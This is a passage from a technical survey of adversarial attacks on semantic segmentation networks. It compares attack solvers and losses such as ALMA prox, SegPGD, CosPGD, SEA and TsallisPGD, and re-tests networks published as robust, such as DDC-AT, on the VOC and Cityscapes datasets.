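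Rony and colleagues do not explain PDPGD's poor targeted results. One possible reason is that its weights have a fixed sum, so the norm gets little weight while the attack has yet to succeed on many pixels. A targeted attack may leave more such pixels because it has to produce one particular class at each pixel rather than any of 18 wrong ones.

Splitting PGD's 40 steps into four runs of ten also had mixed effects. In the untargeted attack with the DLR loss, it lowered the median on VOC from 7.22 to 4.42 but raised it on Cityscapes from 17.75 to 255. In the targeted attack, the short runs failed on all four Cityscapes networks with either loss. Ten steps are apparently too few to make a network assign chosen labels to two million pixels, even with restarts.

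The solvers differed much less with the easy background target on VOC, where nine of the eleven attacks had medians between 0.25 and 0.87 on DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50. Iterative FGSM had a median of 0.47, although it failed on every image in the targeted Cityscapes attack on the same architecture. Someone who tested solvers only on the background target could conclude that the choice of solver hardly matters.

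DAG was the exception on VOC, with a median of about 4. Its step size cannot be the main reason, although its first step with $\eta = 0.003$ already has a norm of 0.77/255, three times ALMA prox's median. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.001, which gives a first step of 0.26/255, only lowered DAG's median from 4.21 to 3.92.

### An adversarially trained network

The adversarially trained network in the benchmark is a DeepLabV3 trained with dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT). In untargeted attacks on this network on Cityscapes, DAG found perturbations with a median size of 16.99/255, more than twice the usual test budget of 8/255. ALMA prox found perturbations with a median size of 0.81/255, less than one step of an 8-bit image.

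The choice of solver can change how much a defence appears to help, as a comparison of this network with an ordinary one shows. The table gives median perturbation norms for untargeted attacks on Cityscapes, multiplied by 255.

| Attack | Ordinary DeepLabV3+ | DDC-AT DeepLabV3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG, step 0.003 | 6.30 | 16.99 | 2.7 |
| FMN | 1.97 | 37.54 | 19 |
| PDPGD | 1.06 | 43.61 | 41 |
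| ALMA prox | 0.24 | 0.81 | 3.4 |

With PDPGD, the defended network appears to need perturbations 41 times as large as the ordinary one, compared with 3.4 times as large with ALMA prox. DAG gives a similar ratio to ALMA prox, even though its norms are more than 20 times as large, because it overestimates the required perturbation by a similar factor on both networks. PDPGD's estimate is much closer than DAG's on the ordinary network but much further off on the defended one.

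These ratios do not isolate the effect of the training, because the architectures differ slightly and Rony and colleagues attacked the DDC-AT network on Cityscapes images at half the width and height. But both differences are the same in every row, so they cannot explain why the ratios range from 2.7 to 41.

The solvers' results differed more for targeted attacks. On the defended Cityscapes network, FMN and PDPGD failed on every image, while DAG's median was 31.60/255 with the larger step and ALMA prox's was 3.64/255. On VOC, the defended network was much easier to attack with the background target, and PDPGD's median of 0.84 was fairly close to ALMA prox's 0.52.

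Fixed-budget attacks support the smaller estimates. Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on each Cityscapes image at 8/255 and kept the most damaging one, which left a DeepLabV3 trained with DDC-AT with 0.04% pixel accuracy. Judging by DAG's median, most images would need about twice that budget or more.

ALMA prox is not always the best solver, however. Halmosi and Jelasity compared it with DAG and PDPGD on another architecture, PSPNet, trained on Cityscapes. On the DDC-AT version, DAG was the most successful of the three, while ALMA prox failed to make 99% of pixels wrong on a significant proportion of the images. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that this kind of training distorts the network's gradients in a way that hinders ALMA prox more than DAG. The 0.81/255 figure is therefore specific to one DDC-AT network, and a different solver might lower it.

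### The 2017 estimates

Arnab and colleagues tested eight architectures, some in several versions, to learn which resist attacks best. The networks ranged from a 1.5 MB one for small devices to one with more than 500 MB of weights. They used 346 VOC images and the 500 Cityscapes validation images, which they shrank to 1024 × 512 because some networks needed too much memory at full size.

They used FGSM and three variants of it. One makes a single step towards the class that the network considers least likely, and the other two repeat these single-step attacks with steps of 1/255. Budgets ranged from 0.25/255 to 32/255, and the number of iterations was

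$$\min(\varepsilon + 4,\; \lceil 1.25\,\varepsilon \rceil)$$

with $\varepsilon$ in units of 1/255. At 0.25 and 0.5 this gives one iteration, so the iterative attacks are identical to the single-step ones. At 1/255 it gives two. The first step moves each colour value to the edge of the allowed range, and the second either leaves it there or brings it back to its original value. The attack cannot reach anything in between.

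Rony and colleagues cite this work as reporting mIoUs of about 50% at 1/255 and contrast it with their own 2.1% at 0.55/255. The 50% describes only the strongest Cityscapes network. These are the mIoUs that Arnab and colleagues measured on Cityscapes, in per cent:

| Network | Clean | FGSM, 1/255 | Iterative FGSM, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 74.4 | 48.9 | 40.2 |
| ICNet | 56.5 | 35.5 | 30.9 |
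| FCN8 | 62.1 | 31.9 | 31.1 |
| Dilated Context | 62.3 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| Dilated Frontend | 59.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 |
| E-Net | 53.4 | 31.0 | 22.6 |

Under FGSM, the other five networks scored between 31% and 36%. A second iteration cut PSPNet's score by almost nine points. Judged by its lowest score across the attacks tested, PSPNet kept about 40% rather than 50%.

The 2.1% figure is for a newer network, DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50, which scores 80.1% on clean images at full size. ALMA prox also computed a separate perturbation for each image, making it as small as it could. The two figures differ in architecture, resolution and attack, so comparing them does not show how much of the gap comes from the attack.

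Tests on other networks suggest that the attack accounts for most of the difference. Halmosi and Jelasity ran ALMA prox on an ordinarily trained PSPNet. In their example, a randomly chosen Cityscapes image, a perturbation of 0.0011 (0.28/255) made the network misclassify 99.18% of the pixels. On VOC, the attacks in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* reduced an ordinary modern network from 77.2% mIoU to 0.6% at 1/255. These tests did not include the 2017 networks, but nothing in the later results suggests that an ordinary network could keep 40% or 50% under a perturbation of that size.

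Some of the 2017 results already suggested that the attacks were weak. On Cityscapes, at a budget of 32/255, FGSM reduced PSPNet to 1.9% mIoU, while iterative FGSM reduced it only to 4.3%. Arnab and colleagues found this surprising, since a single step searches along only one line, and suggested that the dataset might be responsible. Their iteration rule may also have contributed, because it allows only 36 steps of 1/255 at this budget. A colour value that takes more than two steps in the wrong direction therefore cannot reach the limit.

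Arnab and colleagues also found a network whose apparent robustness came from weak gradients. CRF-RNN adds a component to FCN8 that encourages nearby, similar-looking pixels to share a label. It resisted untargeted attacks better than FCN8 did until they applied perturbations computed on plain FCN8, which did more damage than those computed on CRF-RNN itself. The added component makes the network very confident, with an average top probability of 99.1% against 95.2% for FCN8, and this weakens the gradient that an untargeted attack follows. The two networks were about equally robust to targeted attacks.

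Another test defended the VOC version of Deeplab v2 with random JPEG compression. At 8/255, an attack that did not account for the compression left an mIoU of 47.7%. When the attack averaged its gradients over random compressions, the network's mIoU fell to 19.7%, close to the 15.5% it scored without any defence.

Arnab and colleagues concluded that networks such as Deeplab v2, which processes each image at several scales, should be preferred for safety-critical uses because they are inherently robust. That advice depends on how the networks rank, but their CRF-RNN result shows that FGSM came closer to the minimum on some networks than on others.

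### How much the extra computation buys

On an Nvidia A100 GPU, an untargeted ALMA prox attack on DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 took about 162 seconds per Cityscapes image, while DAG with the larger step took 20. Attacking all 500 validation images would therefore take about 22 hours with ALMA prox and less than three with DAG. On VOC, ALMA prox took 28 seconds per image and DAG took 2.

Several solvers had nearly the same budget as ALMA prox, which makes it possible to separate the effect of computation from that of the method. These are the untargeted results for the same Cityscapes network:

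| Attack | Gradients per image | Seconds per image | Median norm × 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 520 | 172 | 255 |
| PGD, DLR | 520 | 180 | 17.75 |
| FMN | 500 | 155 | 1.97 |
| PDPGD | 500 | 161 | 1.06 |
| ALMA prox | 500 | 162 | 0.24 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | about 60 | 20 | 6.30 |

Among the five attacks that used 500 or more gradients, the median ranges from 0.24 to 255, so extra computation cannot explain ALMA prox's lead over the other four. DAG did better than both versions of PGD while using about an eighth as many gradients. ALMA prox took about as long as FMN and PDPGD on this network. On the smaller SegFormer, ALMA prox took 78 seconds and FMN took 59, although Rony and colleagues attribute some of the variation in run times to their shared computing cluster.

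It is harder to tell how much of the gap between DAG and ALMA prox comes from running time. DAG stops at its first success, so a higher iteration limit would not shrink a perturbation that already works. A smaller step makes DAG run longer, but going from 20 to 46 seconds only lowered its median from 6.30 to 5.95. At that rate, DAG would not get near ALMA prox's median of 0.24 in the time ALMA prox takes. The benchmark does not include ALMA prox with only 60 iterations, so it is unclear how much of its advantage would remain if it ran only as long as DAG.

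Even with equal budgets, some attacks may also have had better settings than others. Rony and colleagues chose ALMA prox's settings for segmentation, but they ran PDPGD with the step sizes from its original version for classifiers and FMN with a single step length. Better tuning might bring those two attacks closer to ALMA prox.

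## Attacks at a fixed size: which pixels steer the gradient

The usual fixed-budget attack is PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It did badly in Rony and colleagues' untargeted tests because pixels that were already misclassified dominated its gradient. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several losses that shift the gradient back towards the pixels that are still classified correctly.

### How fooled pixels take over

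The gradient that PGD follows is a sum over pixels:

$$\nabla_x \sum_i L_i = \sum_i \sum_k \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_{k,i}}\, \nabla_x z_{k,i}$$

Here $z_{k,i}$ is the logit of class $k$ at pixel $i$, and $\nabla_x z_{k,i}$ is its gradient with respect to the image. The derivatives $\partial L_i / \partial z_{k,i}$ determine the pixel's weight in the sum. We define the pixel's pull as the length of the vector of these derivatives.

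For cross-entropy, the derivative is $p_k$ for a wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the correct class $y$, where $p$ holds the pixel's class probabilities. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein derive bounds on the squared pull:

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_z L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

A pixel reaches the lower bound when its remaining probability is spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. Both bounds rise as $p_y$ falls, so a pixel pulls harder on the gradient the more confidently the network misclassifies it. The upper bound can be tightened to $2(1-p_y)^2$, which a pixel reaches when one wrong class has all the remaining probability. The pull is therefore between 1 and 1.41 times $1-p_y$.

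With two classes, a pixel's pull is exactly $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$. A correct pixel with $p_y = 0.9$ has a pull of 0.14, a pixel on the boundary has 0.71, and a fooled pixel with $p_y = 0.01$ has 1.40. If an attack has brought 90% of an image's pixels to $p_y = 0.01$ while the other 10% are still at 0.9, the correct pixels supply about 1% of the total pull, although they are the only ones the attack still has to fool.

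In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tracked the loss during attacks and found that misclassified pixels accounted for most of it. They concluded that a rising loss is a poor sign of progress in segmentation, and measured the share of wrong pixels instead. PGD can still raise that share slowly, as small gains on the correct pixels accumulate. On an adversarially trained PSPNet for Cityscapes, it reduced mIoU to 28.79% after 10 iterations, 9.29% after 40 and 3.95% after 100.

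### Reweighting the pixels

SegPGD splits the pixels into those with correct labels, $P^T$, and those with wrong labels, $P^F$, and changes their relative weight during the attack:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda(t)}{d}\sum_{i \in P^T} L_i + \frac{\lambda(t)}{d}\sum_{i \in P^F} L_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels, $t$ the current iteration and $T$ the total. The first iteration ignores wrong pixels completely. By the last, the two groups have almost equal weight, and SegPGD has turned back into ordinary PGD.

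Gu and colleagues raise $\lambda$ because fooled pixels can become correct again if the attack ignores them. They also tried keeping $\lambda$ at zero, which makes the loss similar to DAG's, and fixing it at values from 0.1 to 0.3, but neither worked as well as the rising schedule. However, as $\lambda$ rises, fooled pixels can again outweigh correct ones. In the two-class example, the fooled pixel's weighted gradient exceeds the correct pixel's after about 55 of 300 iterations.

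Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to the hard split as well. A pixel's weight jumps when its label changes, so the direction of the gradient can fluctuate from one iteration to the next. They replaced the split with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the pixel's probabilities and a vector that is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

$$w_i = \frac{p_{y_i}}{\|p_i\|_2}, \qquad L = \sum_i w_i L_i$$

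The weight is near 1 for a pixel that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, and near 0 for one that it misclassifies with high confidence. Small changes in the probabilities change the weight only slightly, and the weighting needs no schedule.

At 8/255 on VOC, 100 iterations of PGD reduced the mIoU of an ordinary DeepLabV3 to 6.79%, while SegPGD reduced it to 2.69% and CosPGD to nearly zero. In one example image, PGD and SegPGD changed most of the image to a label that was correct for one region, so that region stayed correct. CosPGD changed the label there too. The choice of attack also affected which network looked more robust. Under SegPGD, PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three iterations, but less robust from five iterations on. Under CosPGD, DeepLabV3 looked more robust from the start.

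As written, CosPGD differentiates through the weight $w_i$, which shrinks as the pixel becomes more wrong. With two classes, the product $w_i L_i$ peaks at about $p_y = 0.41$ and falls as $p_y$ decreases further, so its full gradient would push a confidently misclassified pixel back towards the decision boundary. Treating the weight as a constant at each iteration avoids this.

The Jensen–Shannon loss gets a similar effect without a separate weight. It measures the distance between the pixel's probabilities $p$ and the label vector $e_y$ by comparing both with their average $m$:

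$$L_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + D_{KL}(e_y\,\|\,m)\right], \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e_y)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has an upper limit. Croce, Singh and Hein show that its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{p_y}{2}\log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$$

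which goes to zero as $p_y$ does. In image classification this would be a serious defect, since the attack would get almost no gradient from a confidently wrong prediction that it still had to change. In an untargeted segmentation attack, those are the pixels that need no more work.

Masked cross-entropy, the simplest remedy, multiplies each pixel's loss by 1 if the network classifies it correctly and by 0 if not. The table compares the pulls for two classes, with CosPGD's weight held constant. The last column covers the earlier image in which 10% of the pixels are still correct.

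| Loss | $p_y = 0.9$ | $p_y = 0.5$ | $p_y = 0.01$ | Share of pull from correct pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1.40 | 1% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 14% |
| CosPGD | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 52% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.71 or 0 | 0 | 100% |

PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so only the relative sizes of the pulls in a row matter.

Giving correct pixels a larger share of the gradient does not always improve the attack. The mask removes a pixel from the sum once it crosses the boundary, so the next step can move it back. The pixel then re-enters the sum, and the attack may oscillate. The Jensen–Shannon loss has its largest gradients at pixels near the boundary, which helps keep them wrong, but its gradients are smaller at pixels that are still confidently correct.

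Croce, Singh and Hein suggest that the budget decides which matters more. With a large budget, most fooled pixels are far past the boundary and rarely cross back, so the attack can ignore them. With a small budget, many pixels stay close to the boundary on either side. Their results on an adversarially trained VOC network fit this explanation. At 4/255, the Jensen–Shannon loss was slightly stronger, leaving 88.7% accuracy against the mask's 89.2%. At 12/255, the mask was much stronger, leaving 31.5% against 38.6%.

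Gu and colleagues had rejected the masked loss, which counts only correctly classified pixels. But when Croce, Singh and Hein compared five single attacks, the masked loss gave the lowest accuracy in 11 of 18 settings. The step size may explain the disagreement. Gu and colleagues used a fixed step of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, which can easily carry a pixel back across the decision boundary, while Croce, Singh and Hein used a method that shortens its steps as it goes.

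### Going after mIoU

All of these losses aim at pixel accuracy. Attacking mIoU directly is harder, because researchers usually compute it from counts pooled over the whole test set, and an attack works on one image at a time. Croce, Singh and Hein get around this with an upper bound. Dropping the false positives from the denominator of a class's IoU can only raise the score, and what remains is the share of that class's pixels with correct labels. For class $s$, this means

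$$\mathrm{IoU}_s \;\le\; \mathrm{Acc}_s, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_s = \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

where $N_s$, the true positives plus the false negatives, is the number of pixels that belong to class $s$. Averaging over classes, and splitting the true positives by image, gives

$$\mathrm{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_s \mathrm{Acc}_s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{images } j}\,\sum_s \frac{TP_{s,j}}{N_s}$$

The right-hand side counts correctly classified pixels, weighting each pixel of class $s$ by $1/N_s$. An attack can lower this weighted count one image at a time by using the class-balanced masked loss, which divides the masked cross-entropy at each pixel by $N_y$, the pixel count of its correct class. Croce, Singh and Hein take these counts from the training images, so the attack uses no information about the test set as a whole.

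In the earlier street scene of 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel would count nine times as much as a road pixel. The scene also shows how loose the bound can be. Labelling everything "road" gives a class-averaged accuracy of 50% and an mIoU of 45%. Labelling everything "pedestrian" gives the same accuracy but an mIoU of 5%, because the 90 false positives lower the mIoU and not the class-averaged accuracy. The balanced loss therefore doesn't directly reward spreading a wrong label over as many pixels as possible.

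Even so, it gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of 18 settings. It leaves pixel accuracy higher, though, because it gives more weight to rare classes that cover little of the image. At 12/255 on the same VOC network, it left 6.7% mIoU and 36.9% accuracy, while the unbalanced mask left 10.3% and 31.5%.

### Starting with a larger budget

The optimiser matters as well as the loss. Croce, Singh and Hein use APGD, which Croce and Hein designed for classifiers in 2020. APGD checks at intervals whether the loss has been improving. If not, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

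A mask would make this check unreliable. Suppose 100 correct pixels have a loss of 0.5 each, for a total of 50. If one step makes the network misclassify 60 of them and raises the loss of the others to 0.6, the masked total falls to 24 (40 × 0.6), and APGD would treat a very successful step as a failure. The attack therefore applies the mask only when it computes the gradient, and measures progress by the unmasked loss.

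In early experiments, attacks sometimes got stuck whatever the loss, even though larger budgets eventually brought the accuracy to zero. The gradients were evidently usable, and the search was stopping at poor solutions. Croce, Singh and Hein therefore run the attack in three stages, with limits of $2\varepsilon$, $1.5\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and divide the iterations between them in the ratio 3:3:4. For a budget of 8/255 and 300 iterations, the schedule is:

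1. Run 90 iterations with a limit of 16/255.
2. Clip the perturbation to 12/255 and run 90 more.
3. Clip it to 8/255 and run the last 120.

The final perturbation stays within the original limit, so the result is as valid as that of any other attack. The larger limits only provide a better starting point. On the VOC network, this schedule beat both 300 iterations at a constant limit and three restarts of 100 iterations for almost every loss, with the largest gains at 12/255.

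### The ensemble and its results

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) consists of three runs of 300 iterations each, using the Jensen–Shannon, masked and balanced masked losses respectively. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the perturbation that leaves the fewest correct pixels in each image.

For mIoU, the best attack for one image depends on the attacks chosen for all the others, because each choice changes the pooled counts. With three candidates for each of VOC's 1,449 validation images, there are $3^{1449}$ combinations, so SEA uses a greedy search instead of trying them all. It starts with whichever attack gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set, then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack if this lowers the overall mIoU. It repeats this until a full round brings no improvement, typically after five to ten rounds. The search needs only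 the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives for each image and attack, so it adds almost no computation. It may miss the worst combination, but an attacker can achieve the mIoU it reports.

Croce, Singh and Hein compared SEA with SegPGD and CosPGD on VOC and on ADE20K, which is harder and has 150 classes. The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU in per cent. The VOC network is a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, trained by PIR-AT, a form of adversarial training that starts from an already robust image classifier. The ADE20K network has the same architecture, and its adversarial training used a two-step attack. On clean images, the VOC network labels 92.7% of pixels correctly and the ADE20K network labels 73.4% correctly.

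| Attack | VOC, 8/255 | VOC, 12/255 | ADE20K, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 | 18.3 / 4.4 |
| SegPGD | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 | 9.9 / 2.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 | 1.8 / 0.3 |
| Masked | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 | 1.1 / 0.4 |
| Balanced masked | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 | 1.6 / 0.1 |
| SEA | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 0.8 / 0.0 |

On the ADE20K network at 1/255, CosPGD left more than a sixth of the pixels correct, while SEA left fewer than one in a hundred. SEA had the lowest accuracy in all 18 settings and the lowest mIoU in all but one, where SegPGD's was 0.1 points lower.

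SEA uses 900 iterations in total and each single attack uses 300, but the extra iterations alone probably do not explain its lead. Raising the limit from 300 to 500 per run lowered the VOC network's scores under SEA by only about 0.1 points. The three losses succeed on different images. At 12/255, the masked loss alone left 31.5% accuracy, adding the Jensen–Shannon run reduced this to 29.4%, and adding the balanced run brought it to 28.1%.

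Halmosi and colleagues ran an earlier version of SEA, which had four losses, alongside six other attacks and found that none dominated all the others. SEA also lacks an attack that works without gradients, so it may overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients.

### How much of the gap comes from the loss

The comparison with SegPGD and CosPGD tested the attacks under different conditions. Neither attack had public code at the time, so Croce, Singh and Hein wrote their own versions from the papers and correspondence with the CosPGD team. They ran these versions with plain PGD at a tuned step size, but ran their own losses with APGD and the three-stage schedule.

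Their CosPGD also differed from the published one. It passed the logits through a sigmoid, which treats each class separately, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues use the softmax, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Using the sigmoid can destroy the weighting. If a fooled pixel has a logit of 10 for its correct class and 14.6 for the only other class, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of about 0.01, so the pixel's weight is about 0.01. The sigmoid of both logits is almost 1, so the weight is 0.71.

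Agnihotri and colleagues reran the attacks on the PIR-AT network with APGD. At 12/255 and 300 iterations, accuracy was 47.4% under the sigmoid version of CosPGD, 34.6% under the softmax version and 35.9% under SegPGD. Matyasko and colleagues later tested six losses on the same kind of network, all with APGD, the three-stage schedule, 300 iterations and a single random start. The table compares their accuracies at 12/255 with the original ones.

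| Loss | Croce, Singh and Hein | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 53.1 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 | 34.6 |
| SegPGD | 45.3 | 35.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Masked | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| TsallisPGD | – | 30.7 |

The Jensen–Shannon and masked results agree to within 0.2 points, so the large changes for CosPGD and SegPGD come from how each team ran them. The gap between CosPGD and SEA, which was 28.5 points in the original comparison, shrinks by about 22 points. SegPGD's gap shrinks from 17.2 points to about 8, and part of the remaining gap comes from SEA using three runs instead of one. Both attacks now do better than the Jensen–Shannon loss, which had looked clearly stronger.

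Plain cross-entropy still gives a weaker attack when everything else is held equal. Replacing it with the masked loss lowers the accuracy from 53.1% to 31.5%. At 4/255, however, the accuracy is between 88.7% and 89.2% with all six losses, so the choice of loss hardly matters where the network resists most attacks. Nobody has published such a rerun for the ADE20K network in the earlier table, so its gap between 18.3% and 0.8% may also be partly due to the optimiser.

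### Losses from 2025 and 2026

TsallisPGD, the attack that Matyasko and colleagues published in May 2026, turns the choice of weighting into a single adjustable number $q$:

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1, the factor disappears and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For lower values, confidently wrong pixels lose influence. With two classes, the pull is greatest at

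$$p_y^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

which is 0.75 for $q = -2$, 0.5 for $q = 0$ and 0.33 for $q = 0.5$. (With more classes, the formula describes the peak of a lower bound on the pull.)

The Jensen–Shannon loss also has its two-class peak at about a third, and it behaves almost exactly like TsallisPGD with $q = 0.5$. On the VOC network at 12/255, the two left 38.4% and 38.5% accuracy. The masked loss gave the same 31.5% as $q = -1$. Much of the difference between the published losses may therefore come from the confidence level at which each one's gradient is largest.

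No fixed $q$ was best in every setting. On the VOC network, the lowest accuracy came from $q = 0.5$ at 4/255, $q = 0$ at 8/255 and $q = -1$ at 12/255. This again fits the idea that an attack with a larger budget does better by concentrating on pixels the network classifies correctly and confidently. TsallisPGD therefore raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. Matyasko and colleagues chose this range from six candidates using separate validation images, then kept it unchanged in every test.

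Across 21 combinations of network and budget, TsallisPGD had the best average rank, 1.38 for accuracy and 1.57 for mIoU. The masked loss came second on accuracy with 2.43, and CosPGD came second on mIoU with 2.57. The differences between attacks are often small, and TsallisPGD is sometimes not the strongest. On a Cityscapes network trained with DDC-AT, the masked loss reduced accuracy to 2.7% at a budget of 1/255, while TsallisPGD reduced it to 4.1%.

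Matyasko and colleagues used SEA's method of combining attacks to merge several TsallisPGD runs with fixed values of $q$, but they did not compare TsallisPGD with the full SEA ensemble. On the VOC network at 12/255, the merged runs left 27.2% accuracy and 7.3% mIoU, compared with SEA's published 28.1% and 5.5%. The higher mIoU is unsurprising, since none of the merged runs weighted the classes.

A 2025 attack by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in *RP-PGD*, refines SegPGD's split. They found that fewer than 1% of the pixels that were wrong on the clean image became correct during 100 iterations of PGD. The pixels at risk of flipping back are therefore mostly those that the attack itself has fooled. RP-PGD gives each group its own weight at iteration $i$ of $N$:

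| Pixels | Weight |
|---|---|
| Correct at every iteration so far | $(2N-i)/2N$ |
| Fooled at some point during the attack | $(i-1)/2N$ |
| Wrong on the clean image | $1/2N$ |

A pixel that the attack has fooled once stays in the middle group even if it is classified correctly again. Early in the attack, this works against the aim of keeping such pixels misclassified. At iteration 10 of 100, a pixel that has flipped back has a weight of 0.045, compared with 0.95 for one that was never fooled. RP-PGD also adds a second loss that pushes the network's average internal features for different classes together, which makes the classes harder to separate in the last layer.

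EroSeg, which Song and colleagues published in January 2026, selects pixels by confidence. It starts with correct pixels whose highest class probability is below 0.8, on the grounds that these are the easiest to change and that their errors will spread to neighbouring pixels. It then raises the threshold:

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 0.8,\; \beta = 0.8$$

The threshold is 0.91 after one iteration, 0.98 after three and above 0.996 after five, so EroSeg soon includes nearly all the correct pixels. After that, it is close to masked cross-entropy, with weights of 0.7 for objects and 0.3 for background.

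On VOC at 8/255, EroSeg reduced mIoU to below 3% after ten iterations and did better than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD at every iteration count from 3 to 50. Song and colleagues did not compare it with SEA or with the masked loss, the method most similar to it, so it is unclear how much the moving threshold adds. For the adversarially trained networks, they report results only for the Carlini–Wagner attack and for PGD with 10 or 20 steps.

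EroSeg starts with the less confident of the correctly classified pixels and moves to the more confident ones, while TsallisPGD shifts its emphasis in the opposite direction. Both report gains over SegPGD and CosPGD, but nobody has compared them directly. The order may matter less than covering both kinds of pixel at some point. The effect of the order may also depend on the number of iterations, since EroSeg's main results come from short attacks and TsallisPGD's from 300 iterations.

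Other recent work changes what the attacker knows or may alter. *FSPGD* (2025) computes a perturbation on one network and uses it for a black-box attack on another. Its loss compares features from the middle of the network, both between the clean and perturbed images and between similar objects within the perturbed image. The attack in *SegPAR* (Song, 2026) uses only the predicted labels and changes only a small number of pixels. It also tracks how many fooled pixels revert between steps. It often did better than PGD₀, a white-box attack with the same limit on changed pixels, and came close to the stronger white-box attack sPGD when very few pixels could change. But both white-box attacks used plain cross-entropy, so part of their weakness may come from the loss.

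## Models published as robust, tested again

The best-known attempts to train robust segmentation networks are DDC-AT, SegPGD-AT and PIR-AT, which all use adversarial training. For each method, other researchers have since attacked either the published networks or retrained copies. The DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT networks had almost no robustness at the usual budget of 8/255. The PIR-AT networks kept most of their pixel accuracy, although researchers disagree about what happens to small objects.

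### DDC-AT

In *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) wanted a network that does well on both clean and perturbed images, so they perturbed only half of every training batch. They used three steps of BIM, which is PGD started from the clean image, with a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255).

DDC-AT adds a division of labour between pixels. During training, the network has three output branches on a shared backbone:

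- The main branch handles all pixels of the perturbed images, plus the clean pixels whose predicted label survives the attack.
- The auxiliary branch handles the clean pixels whose label the attack changes.
- The mask branch learns to predict which of the other two should handle a given clean pixel.

Xu and colleagues reasoned that a single branch has trouble learning from a fragile clean pixel and its perturbed version at the same time. The auxiliary branch trains on the fragile pixels until their labels become stable, and then those pixels move to the main branch. By the end of training, nearly all pixels have moved. Only the main branch remains in the finished network, so the method adds no computation when the network runs.

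On VOC, a PSPNet trained this way scored 76.0% mIoU on clean images, less than a point below an ordinary PSPNet. After six steps of BIM it still scored 33.8%, compared with 5.4% for the ordinary network and 27.9% for one trained on half-clean batches without the extra branches. Xu and colleagues believed that the score had nearly converged after six steps, because running 10 or 20 changed it by no more than 2.5 points. The network scored 67.4% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 61.2% under DeepFool, which they counted as robustness to attacks not used in training. But both attacks come from image classification, and the scores would also be high if the attacks work badly on segmentation.

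The table follows the same type of network through later tests, which used the published weights.

| Tested by | Attack | Budget | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | BIM, 2 steps | 8/255 | 75.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | BIM, 4 steps | 8/255 | 47.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | BIM, 6 steps | 8/255 | 33.8 |
| Gu and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 28.5 |
| Gu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 19.0 |
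| Gu and colleagues | PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 10.5 |
| Croce, Singh and Hein | SEA | 2/255 | 0.1 |
| Croce, Singh and Hein | SEA | 8/255 | 0.0 |

Two steps of 0.01 can move a colour value by at most about 5/255, so the two-step result does not really test robustness at 8/255. The 20-step figures are harder to reconcile. Gu and colleagues used the same budget and step size as Xu and colleagues and differed mainly in starting from a random point. They found a score almost 15 points below the six-step result, whereas Xu and colleagues had seen a change of at most 2.5 points.

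In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, SEA left only 0.2% of pixels correctly classified at a perturbation size of 2/255, a quarter of the size used in the network's adversarial training. CosPGD left 7.1% correct at the same size.

### SegPGD-AT

Gu and colleagues kept the half-clean batches, the budget and the step size, but replaced BIM with their own SegPGD, which puts more weight on the pixels that are still correct. They trained networks with either three or seven attack steps. These are their mIoU scores for PSPNet, in per cent, on clean images and after 100 steps of PGD:

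| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 75.9 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 74.5 | 13.9 | 71.3 | 4.0 |
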